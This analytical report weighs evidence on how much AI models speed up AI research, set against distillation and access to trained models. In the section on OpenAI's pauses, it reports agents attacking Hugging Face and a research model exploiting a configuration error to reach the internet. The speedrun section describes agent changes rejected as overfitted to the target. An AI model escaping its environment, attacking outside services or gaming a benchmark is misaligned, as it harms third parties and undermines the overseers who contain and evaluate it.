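Several published figures show that people at AI companies produce more code than they used to, or hand more work to models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code (added it to the shared version that everyone uses) on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This is a fourfold rise in one kind of activity, on a coding tool rather than on the code that trains models.

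Anthropic has reported that its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model may write longer code to do the same thing, and engineers may have models write code for work they would otherwise have skipped.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started at 1 per cent or less. This figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI help, not how much it benefits. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that the help has become much more valuable, which is reasonable because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments. But OpenAI may also be devoting compute to it in the hope of a benefit it has not yet seen.

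Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research its models do. According to Tadepalli, the company divided model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far each was automated. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers research more broadly than a count of code does, but it does not measure how much sooner the work gets done. Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot check whether the automated categories are the ones that delay new training methods.

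Anthropic also compared the judgement of Claude and human researchers at decision points in AI research. Judgement matters for the part of a project that faster coding does not speed up. Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than the researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Better decisions could save experiment compute as well as staff time, but the comparison does not measure either saving.

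### Measures of speed

Randomised trials give better evidence of speed, though none of those described here took place inside a frontier laboratory. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks (Fortune, 2025). The developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

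That result applies to early-2025 tools, and METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers (a speed-up of about 1.22×) and 4 per cent less for the new ones (about 1.04×), but the confidence intervals for both changes include zero.

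METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

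Other methods give larger estimates but have no control group. METR (2026) examined records of how seven of its own technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that Claude Code made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. The author regards this as a soft upper bound and believes the effect on their overall productivity was substantially smaller. People use coding agents where they help most, and do some tasks only because an agent makes them easy.

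A survey can try to correct for this by asking about value. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, the time saving is large, but the display may add little to the research. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4× to 2×, and METR warns that there are reasons to doubt figures this large. Anthropic's staff reported a larger effect, about 4×, in a survey for the system card that accompanied Mythos Preview. In the same card, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

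We can apply these numbers to the earlier example, in which coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and the laboratory would have gained 3× a year without help. In the table, we treat each reported figure as a speed-up in coding and assume that progress rises in proportion to the number of projects.

| Speed-up in coding | Speed-up of the project | Contribution to the year's efficiency gain |
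|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.13× | 1.15× |
| 2× | 1.25× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 1.43× | 1.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, these contributions would be 6, 12 and 20 per cent of a total gain of 10× a year. They would be smaller if experiment compute ran short, and larger if models sped up the rest of the project too. But there is a limit to how much larger they could plausibly be. If all research ran 4 times faster, the same assumptions would give a gain of 3^4, or 81× a year, which is higher than any central estimate of the total. Those estimates rely mostly on models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not rule out such a jump in 2026, but it is more likely that the reported 4× overstates the speed-up or that much of the speed-up does not apply to work on training methods.

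### Measures of efficiency gained

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct measurement. In this public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every entry trains on the same collection of web text, so a gain cannot come from distillation or better data.

METR (2026) ran six AI models as agents on this problem, starting from the record of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. METR then reran the agents' solutions, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only seem to help. In these reruns, Claude Opus 4.8's solution made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5's about 1 per cent faster. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no confirmed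 improvement.

The competition's maintainer reviewed the changes and rejected some that were fitted too closely to the target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of the gain from GPT-5.5, leaving gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for training other models.

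METR compared this with human work, using interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It estimated that a further 1 per cent gain takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, so $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. The agents did relatively well on small budgets. Opus 4.8 kept up with people until about $3,300, but its returns then diminished quickly. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain costs only $1,000, people overtake Opus 4.8 at $120, and if it costs $10,000, they overtake it at $14,400. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of their costs, while METR left the much smaller cost of people's experiments out of the human figure.

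The interviews also suggest why faster coding may do little for this kind of research. Two contributors, responsible for 25 of the 82 records, said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once they had an idea that worked, implementing it was usually quick, and one late record took about ten minutes. One of them said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. This may not be true of a frontier laboratory, where a single test can occupy thousands of chips.

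The competition measures time rather than FLOP, so a real speed-up may not be a compute efficiency gain. Opus 4.8 got much of its gain by rearranging the training schedule so that the model being trained reached the target about 60 steps sooner, which saves operations. The maintainer's favourite change by GPT-5.5 was a faster way of loading data, a gain of about 0.4 per cent. It reduces the time the chips are idle but not the number of operations needed for training.

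METR's agents worked alone, while laboratories mostly use models to help people. METR (2026) found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to both a person and an AI agent, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Nobody has measured how much the agents sped up those people's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since METR's test, so its results may understate what agents can do now.

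AI systems have contributed to other optimisation problems too. The best-known example is probably AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. METR warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that developers are more likely to report successes. To estimate how much a system like AlphaEvolve adds to the yearly efficiency gain, we would need to know about the problems where it found no improvement, and how soon people would have found the improvements it did find.

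### Whether extra labour can replace experiment compute

If AI tools multiply researchers' labour but the number of chips stays the same, the effect on research depends on how well labour can substitute for experiment compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding labour without adding compute achieves nothing. When σ is large, a team can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones it runs.

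A standard formula for research output R, given labour L and experiment compute E, is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

If L and E both start at 1, tripling or further increasing labour while compute stays fixed has these effects:

| σ | Output if labour triples | Output if labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.7× | no limit |
| 2 | 1.9× | no limit |

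Whether σ is 0.5 or 2 matters little if labour triples, but it matters a great deal for the much larger increases that some people expect from automated researchers.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories respond by using many more chips per researcher, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution.

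One difficulty is that experiments may need more compute as final training runs grow. If a laboratory has to test methods at a tenth of full scale, and its training runs grow tenfold, the same chips will run a tenth as many useful experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

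### When research help becomes self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop in which better AI models speed up research on still better ones. The pace of efficiency gains depends on human labour, AI ability, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research. Efficiency and training compute then determine the ability of the next AI models. Improvements tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop.

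They call an acceleration self-sustaining if efficiency grows faster and faster even when human labour and compute stay fixed. This happens when

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They estimate the effect of efficiency on ability from how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with training compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms, adds roughly 6.5 points. The effect of ability on research effort must therefore be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

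To estimate the actual effect, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave engineers no uplift at that time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported an uplift of 4×. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

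Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think 4× is very likely an overestimate. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. More importantly, the 4× describes staff output, while research effort also includes experiment compute. If staff work made up 40 per cent of a project's time, as coding did in the earlier example, a fourfold uplift would speed up the whole project 1.43×, or about 2 per cent per ECI point. METR's survey figures of 1.4× to 2× would give 2 to 4 per cent per point even if they applied to all of research. These per-point figures are all below 15 per cent, but they are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest point probably has a larger effect than the average.

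The threshold also treats the industry as a single developer. Burtsev's model has a similar threshold but includes several developers that benefit from one another's improvements, so together they can meet the threshold even if none of them would alone. These improvements can spread through access to a rival's model, so restricting that access could slow the industry more than any one company's figures suggest.

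Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result with a model that separates growth in the share of research tasks AI can do from growth in the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Research accelerates only if both grow. If AI did nine-tenths of the tasks with almost no compute, research would still have to wait for people to do the rest. If AI could do more tasks but needed as much compute for each, the same chips would be spread across more work.

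For an acceleration, each kind of progress must grow fast enough relative to research effort to have a ratio above 1. The ratio for the share of tasks is 3.45, estimated from the growing length of tasks that AI models can complete in METR's tests and assuming that a model able to do tasks of a given length can do all shorter ones. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, and his model leaves out limits on experiment compute, which could prevent one.

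Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

### Efficiency rates that may include distillation

Both calculations assume that research effort produced the rate of efficiency improvement that researchers have inferred from released AI models. But some of that improvement may come from distillation, synthetic data or older methods whose advantages grow with scale. If so, the calculations overstate what a given amount of research achieves.

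The error could reverse the result of Cunningham and colleagues. They use an efficiency gain of 3× a year, which covers pre-training up to 2023, when developers had less help from existing models. Updating that rate to Ho's best guess of 10×, while still assuming that research effort triples each year, would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would be enough to meet it. But if 2× of the 10× came from training on other models' outputs and 1.6× from larger scale, research would have produced only about 3.1×, and the threshold would be back at 15 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold now that laboratories use much more inference for coding, which would raise the threshold further.

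Tadepalli's result is even more sensitive because his efficiency ratio is so close to 1. The ratio would fall below 1 if a factor of just 1.07 a year came from something other than research effort. The falling price of inference gets half the weight in his efficiency rate, and Steven Byrnes attributes that fall mainly to distillation. Cheaper inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, whatever the cause. But an acceleration with fixed compute requires the price to keep falling when nobody can train larger teacher models, and the past rate comes from years in which teachers kept growing.

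In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI models lead to more data by raising economic output, which pays for it, rather than by writing the data themselves. Adding a direct link from capability to data would account for training on model outputs, but researchers would need to estimate the strength of that link, which they cannot do from the efficiency rate alone.

For the same reason, we cannot use these models to estimate how much of the efficiency gain came from using AI in research. If a modeller assumes that research effort produced the whole gain, the estimate will attribute all of it to research effort, even if half came from distillation.

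## Using periods and laboratories where access differed

When one laboratory loses a model that a similar laboratory keeps, the difference in their later progress is evidence of how much access helped. Several laboratories lost access to models in 2025 and 2026 because a rival cut them off, a government intervened or they paused their own work. No efficiency results are public for any of these cases, and most of the losses were too short or too partial to show up in released models.

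### Comparing changes in progress

A laboratory may slow down after losing a model for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. Economists deal with this problem by subtracting the change in a group that lost nothing, a method called difference-in-differences. Let g be the base-10 logarithm of a laboratory's yearly efficiency gain, so that g is 1 for a gain of 10×. If laboratory A loses access and laboratory B keeps it, then

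effect = (g_A,after − g_A,before) − (g_B,after − g_B,before).

Suppose A's yearly gain falls from 10× to 6× after it loses access, while B's falls from 10× to 9×. B's fall is the estimate of how much A's gain would have fallen anyway, so A would have gained 9× with access. Losing access therefore reduced A's gain by a factor of 1.5, which is 18 per cent of the 9× gain on a logarithmic scale.

This comparison works only if the two laboratories would otherwise have changed by the same factor and nothing else affected only one of them. A must not have prepared for the loss, for instance by saving a large stock of the model's outputs. A's loss must also not affect B, as it would if B relied on methods that A publishes. Companies are also more likely to cut off a rival that is catching up quickly, whose progress might have slowed anyway.

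The result also applies only to the model that A lost, and it may be close to zero if A's engineers can switch to one nearly as good.

### OpenAI's loss of Claude

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. OpenAI said that it used Claude for benchmarking and safety work, and that this was standard in the industry, according to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had built Claude into internal tools, and that Anthropic would still allow access for benchmarking and safety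 tests.

OpenAI therefore lost coding help from one rival's model, Claude, but kept its own models. GPT-5 was about to come out, so its training was probably too far advanced for the loss to matter, and any effect would have appeared in a later model. By then OpenAI's engineers had GPT-5, which could easily have hidden the effect of losing Claude.

### Chinese laboratories and Claude

Regional limits last longer than this kind of cut-off. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If the rule kept Claude out of Chinese laboratories, researchers could compare progress there with progress at laboratories elsewhere.

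But Anthropic alleges that the rule failed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee.

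Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax uses a length of around 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, Moonshot would have collected about 34 billion tokens, which is also far more than DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.5 billion.

Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It doesn't estimate how much training compute they saved or how their models would have scored without those capabilities. Anthropic supports chip export controls and uses the claim to defend them. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax evidently expected more from the new model than from the previous one, though switching would have been easy.

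Even if the allegations were false, comparing Chinese and American laboratories would not isolate the effect of access to models, because export controls also limit the chips Chinese laboratories can get. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Chinese laboratories can also switch which model's outputs they train on. An analysis of the words that models overuse suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini, although Anson Ho is unsure how much weight to give such evidence.

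One could instead compare the three accused developers with one another, since MiniMax allegedly had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. If Claude's outputs drove their progress, MiniMax should have gained the most. But the three also differ in staff, chips and methods, and Anthropic's count leaves out anything they took from other companies' models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

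The US government caused a more sudden loss of access in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company three days later to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would restore Fable 5 to customers on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

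This was in some ways a good natural experiment, because customers had no warning and the order had nothing to do with how fast their research was going. But they had used the model for only three days and could return to Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every outside laboratory also lost Fable 5 at the same time, so no outside laboratory kept access and could serve as a comparison.

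Anthropic's announcements do not make clear whether its American staff kept using the models internally. If they did, the company could compare their work with that of their foreign colleagues. But people on the same team share code and results, so the foreign staff's loss of access would also affect the American staff's work to some extent.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. It flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A laboratory that compared its work in June and July would therefore measure the combined effect of the model's return and the change in safeguards.

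### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing inference with its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

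These two pauses do not fully separate access from training. The first restricted running models and the second restricted training them, but reinforcement learning needs inference, because a model has to attempt a problem before training can reward the attempt. Stopping inference that executes code therefore also stops reinforcement learning on many coding tasks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but those costs and delays also include the engineering work needed to meet the standards.

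The September pause is even less useful for separating the two. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. According to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models restarted together, 11 days after the pause began. Any slowdown could therefore have come from the loss of either training or inference. OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments before the restart, so its use of AI agents did not stop completely.

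### How small the effect would be

Even a perfectly clean 18-day loss would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is one order of magnitude. Eighteen days then contain 18/365, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude. If access supplies a fifth of that, a laboratory without any models would end the period 0.01 orders of magnitude behind. It would need

10^0.01 ≈ 1.02

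times as much compute to reach the same ability, or about 2 per cent more.

Estimates of training compute are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train o1, but calls this a speculative guess, based on assumptions about which model OpenAI started from and how much compute it added.

Exact compute figures would not solve the problem, because models from the same developer vary so much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. If the variation follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation σ is log 41 / 2.56, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. That is more than 60 times the effect of the 18-day loss. Let d be the effect in orders of magnitude. To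 make the measured difference twice its standard error, we would need

n = 8 (σ / d)²

models with access and the same number without.

| Length of the loss | Extra compute needed | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.4% | 87,000 |
| 18 days | 2.3% | 33,000 |
| 6 months | 26% | 320 |
| 1 year | 58% | 80 |

The study found usable data on only 809 models released over two and a half years. Leading laboratories' main models may vary less than those in this sample, but even if the standard deviation were a tenth as large, the 18-day comparison would need about 330 models in each group.

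The table assumes that access contributes at a steady rate and that the laboratory loses all of it. If losing access suddenly were ten times as harmful, the 18-day loss would be as hard to detect as the six-month loss in the table. But customers who lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 provided a tenth of the benefit they got from access, its suspension would have raised the compute they needed by only about 0.2 per cent.

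### How far open models lag

Lasting differences between laboratories are easier to detect than the effects of a few weeks of different access. For example, researchers track how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each of three eras, using different benchmarks for each era. In the reasoning era, which began with a preview of o1 in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, open models overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 6 months. The researchers describe the catch-up time as halving with each era, though 6 months is about 70 per cent of 8.5.

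Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both results can be right, because matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the best closed model at the time, and developers of closed models keep releasing better ones.

Neither lag measures compute efficiency. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first closed model in the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to the stronger GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1. Both would count as catching up, however much compute their training used. A lag can also shrink because followers buy more chips or train for the benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

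They attribute catching up to both reverse-engineering and distillation but don't estimate how much each contributes. They also estimate how long a developer can use its own model before its rivals can. If the model behind Fable 5 finished training in mid-February, as they suppose, Anthropic had it for 114 days before its customers did. Rivals get access only at release, so the lag measured from release is the right one for studying what they gain from access. However, it leaves out the months when only the owner could benefit.

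### What developer differences include

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* adjusts for compute, which the lag does not. It fits the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where p is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The logarithm of C is to base 10, so β is the improvement from ten times as much compute, and the fitted value is 0.79. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The effect of the last period is 0.69, and 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.88, which is the 7.5-fold shared gain.

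Across all 809 models, the study attributes 32 per cent of the variation in scores to compute, 14 per cent to developers and about 7 per cent to shared progress. The remaining 47 per cent, which these factors do not explain, is the model effect.

The equation has no term for access to trained models. Help that reached every laboratory in the same period would be part of shared progress. The benefit of a teacher model that one developer used regularly would be part of that developer's effect, and the study lists teacher models there alongside better data and engineering. The benefit of a teacher used for a single model would be part of the model effect. Access could account for anywhere from very little to much of these three terms.

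The period effect was 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for late 2024 to early 2025. All the measured shared progress therefore came before the last period, even though developers had better models to run by then. This is weak evidence against a large, immediate benefit shared by all developers. It is of little use for judging gains that only some developers made, and the study leaves out reasoning models, which were the main advance of the last period.

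The size of a developer effect does not measure distillation either. DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic have accused of unauthorised distillation, had the smallest effect of the ten major developers, at 2.3× the efficiency of small developers, compared with 60.5× for Microsoft.

The study's main example of falling compute shows how such figures can hide the contribution of access to a trained model. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The study attributes the saving about equally to shared progress and to developers' own techniques. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling from the original. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^21.4 FLOP would train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens,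 so the figure cannot include the larger model's training. Some of the 50-fold saving therefore depended on having a trained model.

### Learning from a model without running it

When a laboratory releases a model, its rivals gain access to the model and also learn that the approach behind it works. A comparison of the rivals' efficiency before and after the release therefore includes both effects, and the change can't be attributed to access alone.

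A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, without access to the model. Within seven months of its unveiling, the team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. They knew some broad features of AlphaFold 2's design, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. They published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute.

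Rivals learned that o1's approach worked at the same time as they got access to a preview of the model. Imitation and distillation could therefore both have helped DeepSeek catch up to o1 with R1, which took about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 took. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, but if it is true, Anthropic probably relied more on knowing that the method worked than on a large collection of o1's outputs.

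Ho doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a laboratory that immediately understood a rival's method would need perhaps three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do their own research. Leading laboratories can also copy, especially from open models.

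Withdrawing a model can be a better test of the value of access than releasing one, because it changes a laboratory's access without changing what its researchers know about the breakthrough. The test may still understate that value if laboratories that keep the model use it to find and publish better methods, which the laboratory that lost access can then adopt.

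## Designing an experiment and records that could separate the two

In a controlled trial, organisers decide at random which teams may use trained models, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average. The organisers can also keep every team's results secret until the end, so that a discovery by a team with a model does not help a team without one. METR thinks comparing people with and without AI help on a training problem would be very informative, but difficult to organise.

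### A trial with four conditions

The organisers choose a training recipe and a target score, and measure how much compute the recipe needs to reach the target. Every team gets the same recipe, the same number of weeks and the same compute for experiments, and tries to reach the target with as little training compute as possible. At the end the organisers train each team's final recipe themselves and score the models on tests that the teams have never seen. If the starting recipe needs 10^19 FLOP, the average results might look like this:

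| Condition | Compute to reach the target (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No language models | 5 × 10^18 | 2× |
| Models for research help only | 4 × 10^18 | 2.5× |
| Model outputs as training data only | 2 × 10^18 | 5× |
| Both | 1.25 × 10^18 | 8× |

These invented figures provide most of the inputs for the credit rules. Giving research teams both kinds of model access multiplies the gain by 8 / 2 = 4, which is 67 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Research help from models multiplies the gain by 1.25 for teams without model-written data and by 1.6 for teams with it. Model-written data multiply the gain by 2.5 without research help and by 3.2 with it. The Shapley value averages each pair on a logarithmic scale, which gives factors of 1.4 for help and 2.8 for data. Research without models therefore gets 33 per cent of the credit, help 17 per cent and data 50 per cent.

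All four groups do research, so these results do not show how much access helps without research. The organisers could measure this by training the unchanged starting recipe on a standard set of model-written text. If that gave a 1.5× gain, access would get 20 per cent of the credit when counted before research, 67 per cent when counted after it, and 43 per cent by the Shapley value.

The rules have to separate the two kinds of access. In the data-only condition, a team that could send a model any prompt could also ask it for advice, so the organisers would have to supply the outputs or check every prompt. In the help-only condition, they would have to decide whether a team may train on problems generated by a program that a model wrote. Teams in the first two conditions need text that people wrote before language models were common and that has not been filtered with a language model. The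 organisers should also record the compute used to produce the model outputs, so that readers can include it or leave it out.

Teams without language models should keep their other automatic tools. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had several AI agent systems and a conventional program for tuning settings try to cut the compute that a small model uses per token of training text, while the model still predicted text to a fixed standard. The starting recipe used 239 million FLOP per token. The tuning program reduced this to 100 million, and the best agent system, running Claude Opus 5, reduced it to 52 million. That system's gain is 4.6× over the starting recipe but only 1.9× over the tuning program. Total training compute may have fallen by less, since a smaller model can read more text in the ten minutes that each run allowed.

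### What could go wrong in the trial

The organisers would probably struggle to find enough teams. Few people are good at this work, and their results vary widely. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90 per cent of the total speed-up, according to METR. Two prolific contributors estimated the time they had spent on six of their records, which came to between 4 and 53 hours for each 1 per cent gain.

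Suppose that results within one condition have a standard deviation σ of 0.18 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. The formula used earlier for laboratories that lost access, n = 8(σ/d)², then gives these numbers:

| Effect | Teams in each condition |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3 |
| 1.5× | 8 |
| 1.25× | 27 |

A trial would therefore need more than 100 teams to detect a 1.25× effect, and would still miss it about half the time. Comparing the two groups that had research help with the two that did not would halve the number of teams needed and give the average that the Shapley value uses. With too few teams, the confidence interval would include both no effect and a large one, and removing a single team could change the result.

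Researchers who are used to coding agents may also do badly at first without them, so a short trial could overstate the value of access. If this happened, the teams without models would narrow the gap over time, and the performance of people who had rarely used agents would drop least. Some participants might quit or secretly use a model. The organisers should keep every team in its assigned group and score the last recipe of any team that quits.

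Contaminated tests would favour the teams that train on model outputs. If a model's training data included the test questions, its outputs could contain the answers. Teams that train on those outputs would then score much higher on published tests than on newly written ones, and the difference would be smaller for teams without model outputs.

A gap between scores on two sets of tests does not prove contamination. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents spent 104 hours training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained. They raised its score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, but its score on a held-out set of matching tasks rose only from 9.2 to 48.2. Alibaba's own finished version scored 66.5 on the first set and 47.9 on the held-out set, so the held-out set was probably just harder.

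### Small contests as a testbed

Organisers could test the rules on small contests, where a training run takes minutes. AI agents have already produced many results in these contests, though mostly without a comparison group of people working under the same conditions.

METR measured the 1.5 per cent gain on the branch of the speedrun that counts training time. Another branch counts training steps and lets entrants change little besides the optimiser, the schedules and the initial settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents work on this branch for two weeks in the spring. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

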